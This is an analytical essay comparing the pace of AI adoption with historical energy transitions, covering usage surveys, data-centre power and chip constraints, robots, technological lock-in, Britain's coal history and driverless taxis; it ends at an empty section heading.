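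The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week, even though 69% of their firms count as adopters. If every worker in the United States used AI as much as these executives did, AI's share of working hours would be about the same as electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. Executives aren't typical, since some programmers work with AI all day and many cleaners and drivers never use it at work.

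Hours are an imperfect measure of depth, because an hour with AI can replace much more than an hour of ordinary work. Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to estimate that people's requests would take an average of 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it. If those estimates are right and apply to executives, using AI for 1.5 hours a week would save an executive more than two working days. Yet 89% of the executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The likeliest explanations are that Claude overestimates the time saved, that people ask it to do things they would otherwise have skipped, and that they spend the saved time on other work. Time spent fixing its mistakes probably matters too, since Anthropic put Claude's success rate on these requests at 67%.

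Surveys of working hours also leave out work that AI does with nobody present, such as sorting a company's invoices overnight. Anthropic sells its models to businesses that build them into their own software, and in about three-quarters of the requests it sampled, those customers delegated a task outright. To match the energy series, researchers would have to estimate how many hours of human work this unattended AI replaces.

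The volume of use has grown much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the company was processing 50 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled over that time, which implies a rise of up to twentyfold in tokens per user. But tokens are closer to tonnes of coal than to useful light, because a model that writes longer answers uses more tokens without necessarily being more useful.

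Surveys of how often people use AI show a slower rise. Epoch AI cites a Gallup poll in which the share of people using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025. That implies a Δt of about fourteen years, similar to the Δt implied by Microsoft's figures for the United States. A Pew survey found almost no change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people thought they interacted with AI.

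AI is used most heavily in software. Microsoft counted 2.3 million code changes made with AI agents and accepted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025. Programming and related work made up about a third of Claude conversations in November 2025. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, up from 21% in January, so use became slightly more concentrated even as the models got better at other tasks. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI cites, most organisations in 2025 were not using agents in any given function, and in almost every function at most a few per cent were using them at scale. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so newer figures would probably be higher.

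Executives expect AI to raise productivity more over the next three years. On average they predicted a total gain of 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year, while American executives predicted 2.25%. Even if adoption by firms continues at its present pace, the average effect they forecast would barely show up in national statistics. Their forecast is worth taking seriously because firms have predicted their own adoption well, but predicting whether they will buy a technology is easier than predicting how much it will raise their productivity.

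### Evening out across the United States

A technology can also spread as places that use it less catch up. Anthropic measures this with a usage index, which divides a state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Between August and November 2025, states with low scores gained on the others. If this trend continues, Anthropic estimates that all states will reach equal use per person within two to five years, about ten times faster than important technologies spread in the twentieth century.

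The estimate comes from a simple model in which each state's distance from 1, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks by the same factor β every three months. The time to close 90% of the gap is

quarters = ln(0.1) / ln(β)

The simplest calculation gives β = 0.77, or a convergence time of just over two years. But random error makes states seem to converge when they haven't, because a state that scored too low in August by chance will usually score higher in November. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August score from the jobs its people do, and got β of 0.86 to 0.89, or four to five years. For twentieth-century technologies, it assumed β = 0.99, which gives 57 years.

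The arithmetic behind "ten times faster" is therefore fine, but it compares the spread of Claude use with the spread of jobs. The fifty-year benchmark comes from a study by Kalanyi and colleagues of how long jobs related to a new technology take to spread across the country. Hiring specialists requires employers, training and often a local industry, while using Claude requires a web browser. People all over the country probably began using many twentieth-century technologies, such as personal computers, long before the related jobs had spread evenly. A fair test would track how fast AI jobs spread between states, or compare how fast Americans took up Claude and an earlier consumer product.

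Three months is also very little data. After the correction for random error, only one of the two estimates was statistically distinguishable from no convergence, and only by a lenient standard. Most students are also on holiday for much of August, whereas coursework made up 19% of Claude conversations in November, so the start of term could have raised use more in some states than in others.

Equal use also doesn't mean high use, because every state could end up with one person in ten using Claude for an hour a month. Across countries, Anthropic found no sign of convergence over the same period. Use there follows income closely, and a country with 1% more income per person tends to have about 0.7% more Claude use per person.

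### Which year should the clock start?

Stanford HAI dates each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. The 2022 date is debatable because AI is much older than ChatGPT. Researchers founded the field in the 1950s, and the Census question counts machine learning and voice recognition, which businesses were using long before 2022. Epoch AI responds to this objection by arguing that language models before about 2020 were too poor to be the same technology for practical purposes.

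The choice of start date affects how much faster AI appears to be spreading than earlier technologies. The table applies three start dates to Epoch AI's comparison with household technologies. GPT-3 powered OpenAI's first commercial service for outside developers, and the transformer is the design that nearly all current language models use.

| Start date | Years to 10% of Americans using ChatGPT weekly | Years to 30% |
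|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 2 | About 2.5 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | About 4.5 | About 5 |
| The transformer, June 2017 | About 7.5 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI's trend for household technologies | About 8 | About 10.5 |

AI is ahead of the trend from any of these start dates, but from 2017 its lead at the 10% level almost disappears. The start date would have to be before about 2015 for AI to fall behind the trend at both levels. 2022 is the fairest start date for comparison with Epoch AI's data, because the household curves also begin when families started to buy a product, well after its invention. The electricity curve, for example, begins with the first wired homes rather than with Faraday's experiments.

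Crawford dates the start of steam much earlier, to Newcomen's mine pump. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the first sale of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, in the early 1980s. Bento and Wilson end the formative phase when a technology reaches 2.5% of its potential adopters. American firms were near that level in 2022 or 2023, since 3 to 5% were using AI to produce goods or services by the end of 2023. That would give AI a formative phase of about forty years, compared with 85 for stationary steam engines and an average of 22 for energy technologies.

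Turnover time avoids most of this argument because it is measured from when adoption reaches 10% of its final level, however long that took. A forecaster who dates AI from 1956 and one who dates it from 2022 should calculate the same Δt for firms from the Census figures. They will still disagree about how long the next technology of this kind might stay in laboratories before it starts to spread.

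## How far do power, chips and machines limit AI's spread?

Turnover times for people and firms measure how quickly they start using AI, which takes little more than a phone and an internet connection. But its answers come from data centres full of specialised chips, and the largest draw as much electricity as a city. Physical work, such as picking fruit or fitting pipes, also needs a robot or another machine. These requirements differ so much that a single speed for AI's spread would mean very little.

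### Four layers of AI

In the American and Soviet transport systems, replacing locomotives on existing track took about 12 years, upgrading a network took about 26, and building the railways took 37 to 54. The table pairs each layer of AI with the case it most resembles.

| Layer | What has to be added | Closest case in transport | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps on existing phones and computers | An account | New locomotives on old track | People may open an account long before they change how they work |
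| Chips and data centres | Chips, buildings, cooling equipment | Between new locomotives and a network upgrade | One company can build a whole site, but only a few factories make the chips |
| Power supply | Generators, transformers, sometimes long-distance lines | A network upgrade, or a new network where lines are missing | Companies can generate power on site |
| Robots and other machines | The machines, factories to make them, often a new workplace | A new network | A robot that worked well in buildings designed for people would need few other changes |

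A data centre depends less on neighbouring sites than a stretch of railway did on neighbouring track, since cables already reach most towns and one site in Tennessee can serve users anywhere. The turnover times for transport don't carry over directly, though, because they depend on the final level, and nobody knows how much computing capacity the world will eventually want.

In *Innovation with grains of salt*, Vaclav Smil similarly calls computing the most important exception to his view that invention has not been speeding up. He points out that the world still makes its electricity, steel and cement much as it did fifty years ago. AI needs these older technologies as well as computing.

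### Spending and waiting times

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. That is a little over 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad and about a third of Amazon's spending is outside its cloud business. Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

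The companies may not be able to keep raising that figure for long. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. They will have to fund further increases through borrowing, new investors or higher revenue from AI.

In 2026, however, late deliveries were also holding Microsoft back. It cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with data centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

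*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that data centres will have a capacity of about 56 gigawatts in the United States, more than 24 in China and about 31 in the rest of the world at the end of 2026. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, most of them not built for AI. Consumption is lower than capacity because data centres rarely run at full capacity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030.

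Buyers wait years for the equipment that supplies this power. In August 2026, Siemens Energy was quoting three years or more for a gas turbine and had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). If the company fills orders in sequence, these figures imply deliveries of at most about 23 gigawatts a year, yet it had just booked 15 gigawatts in one quarter. Its American rival GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

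In mid-2025, large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that the grid can carry it or a site can use it, took about two and a half years to arrive, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant completed in 2023 had requested its connection about five years earlier.

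Chip factories are no quicker to bring into production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production in response to demand, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy also plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030. Its executives told analysts that high demand for turbines could last through 2035 and that many industries besides data centres were buying (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Manufacturers need to expect lasting demand before they build factories, but that demand also means AI companies will be competing with other buyers for years.

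Despite the queues, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is tenfold growth in about two years. New energy sources in the twentieth century took a decade to grow as much. The sites already planned imply slower growth from here. Epoch AI expects the largest site's capacity to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, doubling about every ten months. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Companies could still announce a larger site, but they would have little time to build it by then.

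### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has plenty of power and too few good chips. Its electricity boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States in AI, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) tested how much that advantage had achieved at one site in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate the chips inside. They compared the site with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI division, formerly the company xAI.

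The dates and power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*. IT power is the power available to the computers, excluding the power used for cooling.

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| First chips running | October 2025 | June 2025 |
| IT power in use by August 2026 | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
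| Compute per megawatt | About 1,175 | About 476 |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, because Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's compute.

The difference per megawatt comes from the chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 have about two and a half times the performance of an H100. American export controls keep Huawei from the best manufacturing equipment and memory. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Nvidia has 73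 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia will be getting nine times as much computing from each gigabyte.

Comparing two sites doesn't show how two countries compare. China has more than 40% as much total data centre capacity as the United States, and its companies may spread their chips over more places. Even in the United States, very large sites have only a modest share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 such sites in late 2025, with about 15% of all the AI compute delivered worldwide.

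The comparison is still useful for forecasting, because the scarcest input differs from country to country. More power stations would do little for Horinger, where Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty. In Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centres in the world, there might be no power available for new chips.

### Smil's fifty gigawatts

In February 2026 Smil argued that the energy system will hold AI back. According to Fundación Bankinter's summary of his webinar, he started from forecasts of about 50 gigawatts of new American capacity by 2030 and about 100 worldwide. A gigawatt is roughly the constant consumption of a city of a million people in a rich country, so the American forecast is equivalent to adding about fifty such cities. He thinks wind and solar are too intermittent to supply this without far more storage than exists, and that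 there isn't enough spare gas. Small modular reactors, compact nuclear plants that companies hope to build in series, don't yet operate commercially in the West.

His arithmetic on the reactors is wrong. He assumes about 50 megawatts each and concludes that the American figure would take thousands by 2030, but 50 gigawatts would take 1,000 reactors of that size. The world figure would take 2,000. Some designs are much larger, and the United States would need only about 170 of a 300-megawatt model. His conclusion still holds, because the first of these larger reactors in the West, at Darlington in Ontario, is due only around 2030.

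History gives less support to his broader claim that growth on this scale is too fast for an energy system. Fifty gigawatts running continuously for a year is 438 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of what American power stations generate in a year. Their yearly output rose by about 450 terawatt-hours between 1995 and 2000. From 2000 to 2004, American companies built close to 200 gigawatts of new capacity, nearly all of it gas-fired, including almost 60 gigawatts in 2002 alone.

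The United States added nearly 49 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, but about 30 of those were solar and 10 were batteries. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the year's additions probably supply about as much electricity as 12 gigawatts running constantly. Meeting Smil's figure over five years would take 10 gigawatts a year, leaving almost nothing for electric cars, factories or replacing old plants. China added about 430 gigawatts in 2024, mostly wind and solar. Its electricity use rose that year by the equivalent of some 70 gigawatts running constantly, which is more than the United States would need for AI over five years.

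Smil's durations for coal and oil measure how long the world took to change energy sources. Meeting AI's demand for power requires only expanding an existing system, since new gas turbines can supply the same grid, and energy systems have often grown by 10% in five years. The better argument for delay is that American electricity demand barely grew for about fifteen years after 2005, so turbine makers and utilities cut capacity. Rebuilding it takes several years rather than several decades.

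The 50-gigawatt figure may also be too high or too low. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that American data centres would use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, an average increase of only 27 gigawatts. Spending has risen a great deal since then. Smil himself distrusts five-year forecasts, expects computing to become more efficient and thinks a significant part of the predicted demand is hype.

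### Generating power on site

Smil says companies can install gas turbines in months. That is true of small mobile ones, and it has already changed how some data centres get built. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes how xAI, after utilities said power would take years, brought in mobile gas generators and started up its first Memphis site in four months. Cleanview puts the wait for a grid connection at more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power and ran on about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts.

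These turbines average about 22 megawatts, small enough for a lorry to deliver, and they show the advantage that small, standard units have over large plants. But the stock is limited, and a company that rents one gets ahead of other customers without adding to the world's supply, so renting will work less well for the twentieth company than it did for the first. The site also depends on them completely. When campaigners sought an emergency injunction to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

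Companies will pay a lot for early power because power is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. Google says 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking, which have useful lives of about six years, and 35% on data centres. If Colossus 2 has the same split and its buildings last twenty years, the equipment and buildings cost about $4.5 billion a year before interest. Electricity at $100 a megawatt-hour would add about $0.8 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about 16%, which is probably much less than the owner would lose by opening a year late.

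### Cheaper answers and better chips

The cost of a given amount of AI output has fallen faster than the cost of any energy technology. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of steam engines per kilowatt fell only about fourfold in 140 years. Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, though this is a forecast from a company defending its spending.

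Falling costs let more people use AI, but they haven't ended the shortage of compute, because people move on to newer models and longer tasks as soon as they can afford them. Prices had been falling for four years when Hood described excess demand.

Better chips ease the limit on power more directly. Epoch AI has estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. If that continues, chips bought five years from now would do about 5.4 times as much work on the same electricity, so replacing every chip on a site could multiply its output without a new power line. Older buildings may not allow this. Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, which is more than ordinary cooling can handle.

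### How long the equipment lasts

Power stations last thirty or forty years and AI chips about five, which makes a large difference to how quickly an industry can change its equipment. If each item lasts exactly L years and the stock contains equal numbers of every age, owners replace a share t/L of it in t years. They reach 80% when

t = 0.8 × L

Chips that last 5 years → 4 years
Power plants that last 30 to 40 years → 24 to 32 years

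Using Google's six-year figure for server life, replacing 80% of servers takes a little under five years. But owners don't scrap everything on schedule. If they instead retire a random fifth of their chips each year, replacing 80% takes about seven years. Power plants are retired more slowly, and the same calculation for them gives 47 to 64 years. On either assumption, chips turn over at least six times as fast as power plants.

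Short equipment life helps new chips replace old ones, but it doesn't speed up the first installation, and most AI data centres are new. A company that already owns a building with power and cooling can install the latest chips as soon as it can buy them, but a company without one has to wait for the building and the turbines. Catalytic converters likewise reached new cars long before they reached the whole fleet.

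Fast replacement also makes AI's capacity easier to lose. When railway companies went bankrupt in the nineteenth century, the track remained and later owners ran trains on it. If investors stopped paying for AI, the buildings and power lines would last for decades, but most of the chips would be worn out or obsolete after about six years.

### Does compute limit how many people can use AI?

Simple use takes very little compute. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said an average ChatGPT question used 0.34 watt-hours, and Google gave a figure of 0.24 for a typical text question to its Gemini model. The table shows the average power needed to serve a billion people, about as many as were using AI by mid-2026, at three levels of use. The estimates use 0.3 watt-hours per question and Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and assume that users in different time zones keep the chips busy all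 day.

| What each person does every day | Power for a billion people | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 20 short questions | 0.25 GW | 0.3 million |
| Runs an AI agent for 8 hours on a tenth of an H100-equivalent | 28 GW | 33 million |
| Runs agents for 8 hours on a whole H100-equivalent | 283 GW | 333 million |

A quarter of Colossus 2 could handle the short questions. The heaviest use would need more than twenty times the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by late 2025, and almost three times the 100 gigawatts that Smil thinks will be very hard to find. The estimates in the two lower rows are rough, because the compute an agent needs varies greatly with the model and the task.

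So a shortage of compute mostly limits how intensively people use AI. A billion people can chat with a model while only a few million have one working for them all day. AI companies already ration heavy use through higher prices and caps on subscriptions. The slow rise in the number of firms using AI therefore has little to do with power or chips.

However, AI's economic effect depends on how much work it does, so compute could matter a great deal. Compute also determines who gets the most capable models first. If the best new model takes a hundred times as much compute per task as an older one, its owner can offer it to only a small number of customers. Similarly, a single electric lamp needed little power, but the heavy uses that transformed factories had to wait for larger power stations and regional networks.

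### Robots

Robots are the slowest layer. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, or about one for every 750 workers of all kinds worldwide. The stock grew by 9% that year. If robots are still far below their final level, that growth rate implies a turnover time of about 51 years, similar to that of a national energy transition and five times the estimate for firms adopting AI.

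Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, but annual installations have stayed between about 525,000 and 555,000 since 2021. The Federation assumes that a robot lasts twelve years, so if installations stayed at 542,000 a year, the number in use would level off at about 6.5 million, only 40% above its 2024 level. China accounted for more than half of the new robots, so the world figure depends heavily on investment there.

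Most of these machines are arms that repeat a programmed movement, so they are a poor guide to demand for robots that can see, plan and move around a building. Better AI could make such robots useful in many more jobs. It might also raise the output of existing machines through new software, which could spread as quickly as an app. But manufacturers still have to build each new robot, and the research firm Omdia estimates that they shipped only about 13,000 human-shaped ones in 2025.

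If output doubled every year from there, it would take about thirteen years to make 100 million robots, equal to under 3% of the world's workers. American car makers raised their output from about 4,000 cars in 1900 to 181,000 in 1910, doubling it every 22 months. At that pace, making 100 million robots would take about 22 years.

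## Do organisations and regulation slow AI as they slowed energy systems?

A firm can use AI for paperwork without buying a gas turbine or a robot, yet about three-quarters of American firms still weren't using AI in the late summer of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to organisations, laws and habits. These are forms of lock-in. Energy researchers have a theory of how lock-in arises, and British coal is a long case on which to test it.

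### How a technology gets locked in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur built a mathematical model of two technologies, A and B, that each become more attractive as more people use them. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each picks whichever is worth more to them when they arrive.

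Suppose customers value their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 5, and every existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once

5 + 0.1 × (users of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (users of B)

which happens when A leads by more than 50 users. After that everyone chooses A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that one side always reaches this point sooner or later, and that the order in which customers arrive decides which side it is. With these numbers it takes about 2,600 customers on average. Once A is 1,000 users ahead, B has to improve by more than 95 points, from a starting value of 10, before even its natural supporters choose it. A small subsidy for B would achieve nothing, which fits Arthur's conclusion that standard taxes and subsidies don't easily undo lock-in.

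The model assumes that nobody ever switches back and that each new user adds as much value as the last. Both assumptions make lock-in look more permanent than it is. Some of the standard examples are also weak. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the QWERTY keyboard had beaten a better layout. Nuclear power may be a better example. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan says that engineers considered light-water reactors inferior, and he attributes their dominance largely to their head start.

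*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) also considers the role of companies and governments. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed the least promising way to power a carriage, because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a cheap by-product of kerosene, and once petrol cars were ahead, mass production made them cheaper. Suppliers, garages, engineering departments, motoring clubs and unions then grew up around them. Their associations lobbied for roads, the roads attracted drivers, and drivers' fuel taxes paid for more roads.

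Unruh argues that financing and career incentives both favour established technologies. American companies financed nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own cash, so most investment came from firms that were already successful, which tended to spend it on what they already made. Officials may lose their jobs if they approve an unfamiliar power station and the power fails, so they approve familiar ones.

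Unruh cites the economist Oliver Williamson's finding that laws and government bodies change over decades, and culture and norms over centuries. If AI has to wait for such changes, "decades" is a reasonable forecast. But Unruh also says that lock-in has only ever delayed the replacement of a technology, and that newcomers introduce the replacement more often than established firms do.

### Britain and coal

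Coal took about three centuries to replace most other energy sources in Britain. Allen (2013), in *Energy Transitions in History*, puts its share of energy in England and Wales at 10% in 1560, 35% in 1660, 64% in 1760 and 93% by 1860. A logistic curve through the last two figures reaches 90% in about 1841, so the turnover time, from 10% to 90%, was roughly 280 years. Most of the rise came before the steam engine mattered much.

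Britain's exit from coal also started early and went slowly. Its coal output and employment peaked in 1913, according to the energy economist Peter Pearson. Turnheim and Geels (2012), in *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions*, trace the industry's decline through two case studies, covering 1913 to 1967 and 1967 to 1997. From the late 1940s the state owned both the mines and the power stations. Ministers and civil servants under Labour and Conservative governments wanted more imported oil and nuclear power, and fought a long political contest with coal's supporters. Grubler and colleagues contrast this slow exit with southern Europe's faster one.

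The last stage of Britain's move away from coal looks quite different. Coal supplied about 40% of British electricity in 2012 and none twelve years later, according to E3G's *Last UK coal power station closes*. Britain had opened the world's first coal-fired power station in London in 1882, and in 2024 it became the first G7 country to close its last one. Lempriere, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, give four causes: enough alternative supply, an end to building coal plants, a price on pollution, and a closing date announced a decade ahead.

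So Britain was early to stop burning coal in power stations but late to stop using it altogether. This is probably because replacing coal in homes, trains and factories meant new heating systems, locomotives and machinery, while a household whose electricity comes from wind instead of coal keeps the same sockets. Two of the four causes were also government decisions to protect the climate, which fits Unruh's (2002) argument that escaping lock-in may take a push from outside the system.

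The three hundred years it took to build the coal system would have been a very bad guide to the twelve it took to remove coal from power stations. Some of coal's effects last, though. Fouquet (2016), in *Path dependence in energy systems and economic development*, cites studies that link living near a nineteenth-century coal mine in Britain or the United States with a less entrepreneurial culture today.

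### "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats AI as the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but did so through people and institutions. It describes four stages in AI's development and spread, each slowed by something different. According to Narayanan's slides, researchers crowd into the same few ideas, products are less reliable than the models' test scores suggest, users need time to learn, and organisations, laws and norms need longer still to adapt.

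The limits are tightest where mistakes can hurt people. In safety-critical uses, the essay claims, diffusion "lags decades behind innovation", partly because testers can't foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work. Its example is a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Yet the example is also evidence against slow diffusion, because hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool by the time independent researchers published that result in 2021. Finding out whether it worked took longer than adopting it.

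In September 2025 the two men clarified in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's mind about it. They expect impacts to be slow even if abilities improve quickly, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. They also distinguish two kinds of delay. People's habits change slowly but predictably, while problems that many parties must solve together, or that require an ageing institution to reform, may last for an unknowable time. They describe their view as partly a prescription, since they think society should keep some of these obstacles.

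They accept that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", which is its main weakness as a forecast. Someone could agree that AI has to pass through all four stages and still expect this to take six years. The framework doesn't establish how long each obstacle lasts, so the claim that the process will take decades needs separate evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis shifted in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says their framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously. A year earlier, he and Kapoor had written that the field was "nowhere close" to it. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit organisation to research the bottlenecks.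 They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities, but they now say that institutions need serious reform. Even a critic of the essay, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts its points about slow diffusion in safety-critical fields.

### Which obstacles money can remove

Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, say that fossil energy is especially prone to lock-in because it needs so much capital and its infrastructure lasts so long. Fouquet likewise thinks infrastructure lock-in is arguably the most powerful and long-lasting kind. Software has much less of this problem, and most office AI doesn't have to replace an old system. A clerk can use a chatbot alongside a thirty-year-old payroll program without giving anything up, whereas a customer in Arthur's model who chooses technology B loses all the benefits of A. The parts of lock-in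 that carry over to AI are mostly the ones Unruh added.

| Source of lock-in | Fossil energy | AI | What would shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing systems | Power stations, pipelines and grids | Old software that AI has to read from and write to | Mostly money |
| Shared standards | Voltages, fuel grades | Records scattered across departments in formats that don't match | Money and managers' attention |
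| Skills | Engineers trained on existing plant | Staff who know their job but not how to check AI's work | Money, then months or a few years of practice |
| Permission | Planning and utility regulators | Professional licences, approval of medical devices | Mostly time, though more officials would help |
| Blame for harm | Long-settled rules and insurance | Often unclear who pays when AI makes a mistake | Court cases and new laws, so time |
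| Trust | Familiar machines with known faults | Customers' and managers' confidence | A track record |

AI companies are already spending on the first three rows of the table. OpenAI sends its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, much as Detroit's electric utility offered manufacturers free engineering help in 1905.

Even large budgets can fail to replace a system that can never stop running. Unruh reported in 2000 that America's air traffic controllers still relied on equipment from the 1950s and 1960s, after nearly two decades of modernisation that had cost more than $41 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor used the same example 25 years later.

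Trust can be put into numbers, at least roughly. If a system has worked n times without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. To show that it fails less often than some rate p therefore takes

years = 3 / (p × uses per year)

American drivers kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer on that measure. A hundred cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need 48 years, and 2,500 cars would need about two. More funding could provide the larger fleet, but nobody sensible would allow 2,500 unproven cars on the road, so the first years go slowly. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they give an earlier indication of safety.

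Where a failure does little damage and shows up at once, the same formula gives days or hours. Consistency also matters, because an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a fifty-step job without an error only about 60% of the time. For this reason, a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy.

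### Driverless taxis

Waymo is the usual example of a slow start. Google began the project in 2009, and several of its first engineers had worked on cars for the US defence department's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and in August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. By the end of 2025 it was also carrying passengers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Miami followed in January 2026.

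Regulation explains a fairly small part of the delay in driverless cars. Arizona had hardly any rules, yet Google's engineers still took eleven years to launch a driverless service in Phoenix. San Francisco followed almost three years later. California's stricter permits can explain at most those three years, and the city is also much harder to drive in. Most of the delay was the time it took to get from a car that usually drives well to one that can be left to drive alone, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's second stage.

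Once the cars were good enough, Waymo's service grew quickly, from about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and about 450,000 by December 2025. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, after Second Thoughts had used it as an example of slow progress early that year. The fleet had about 2,500 cars, each giving about 26 rides a day, and further growth depends on building cars as well as getting permits.

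Trust can also fall. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding in the same city under the same regulators. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, and it reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This suggests regulators were responding to individual companies' records, though a worse accident might have stopped every company.

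### Medicine and programming

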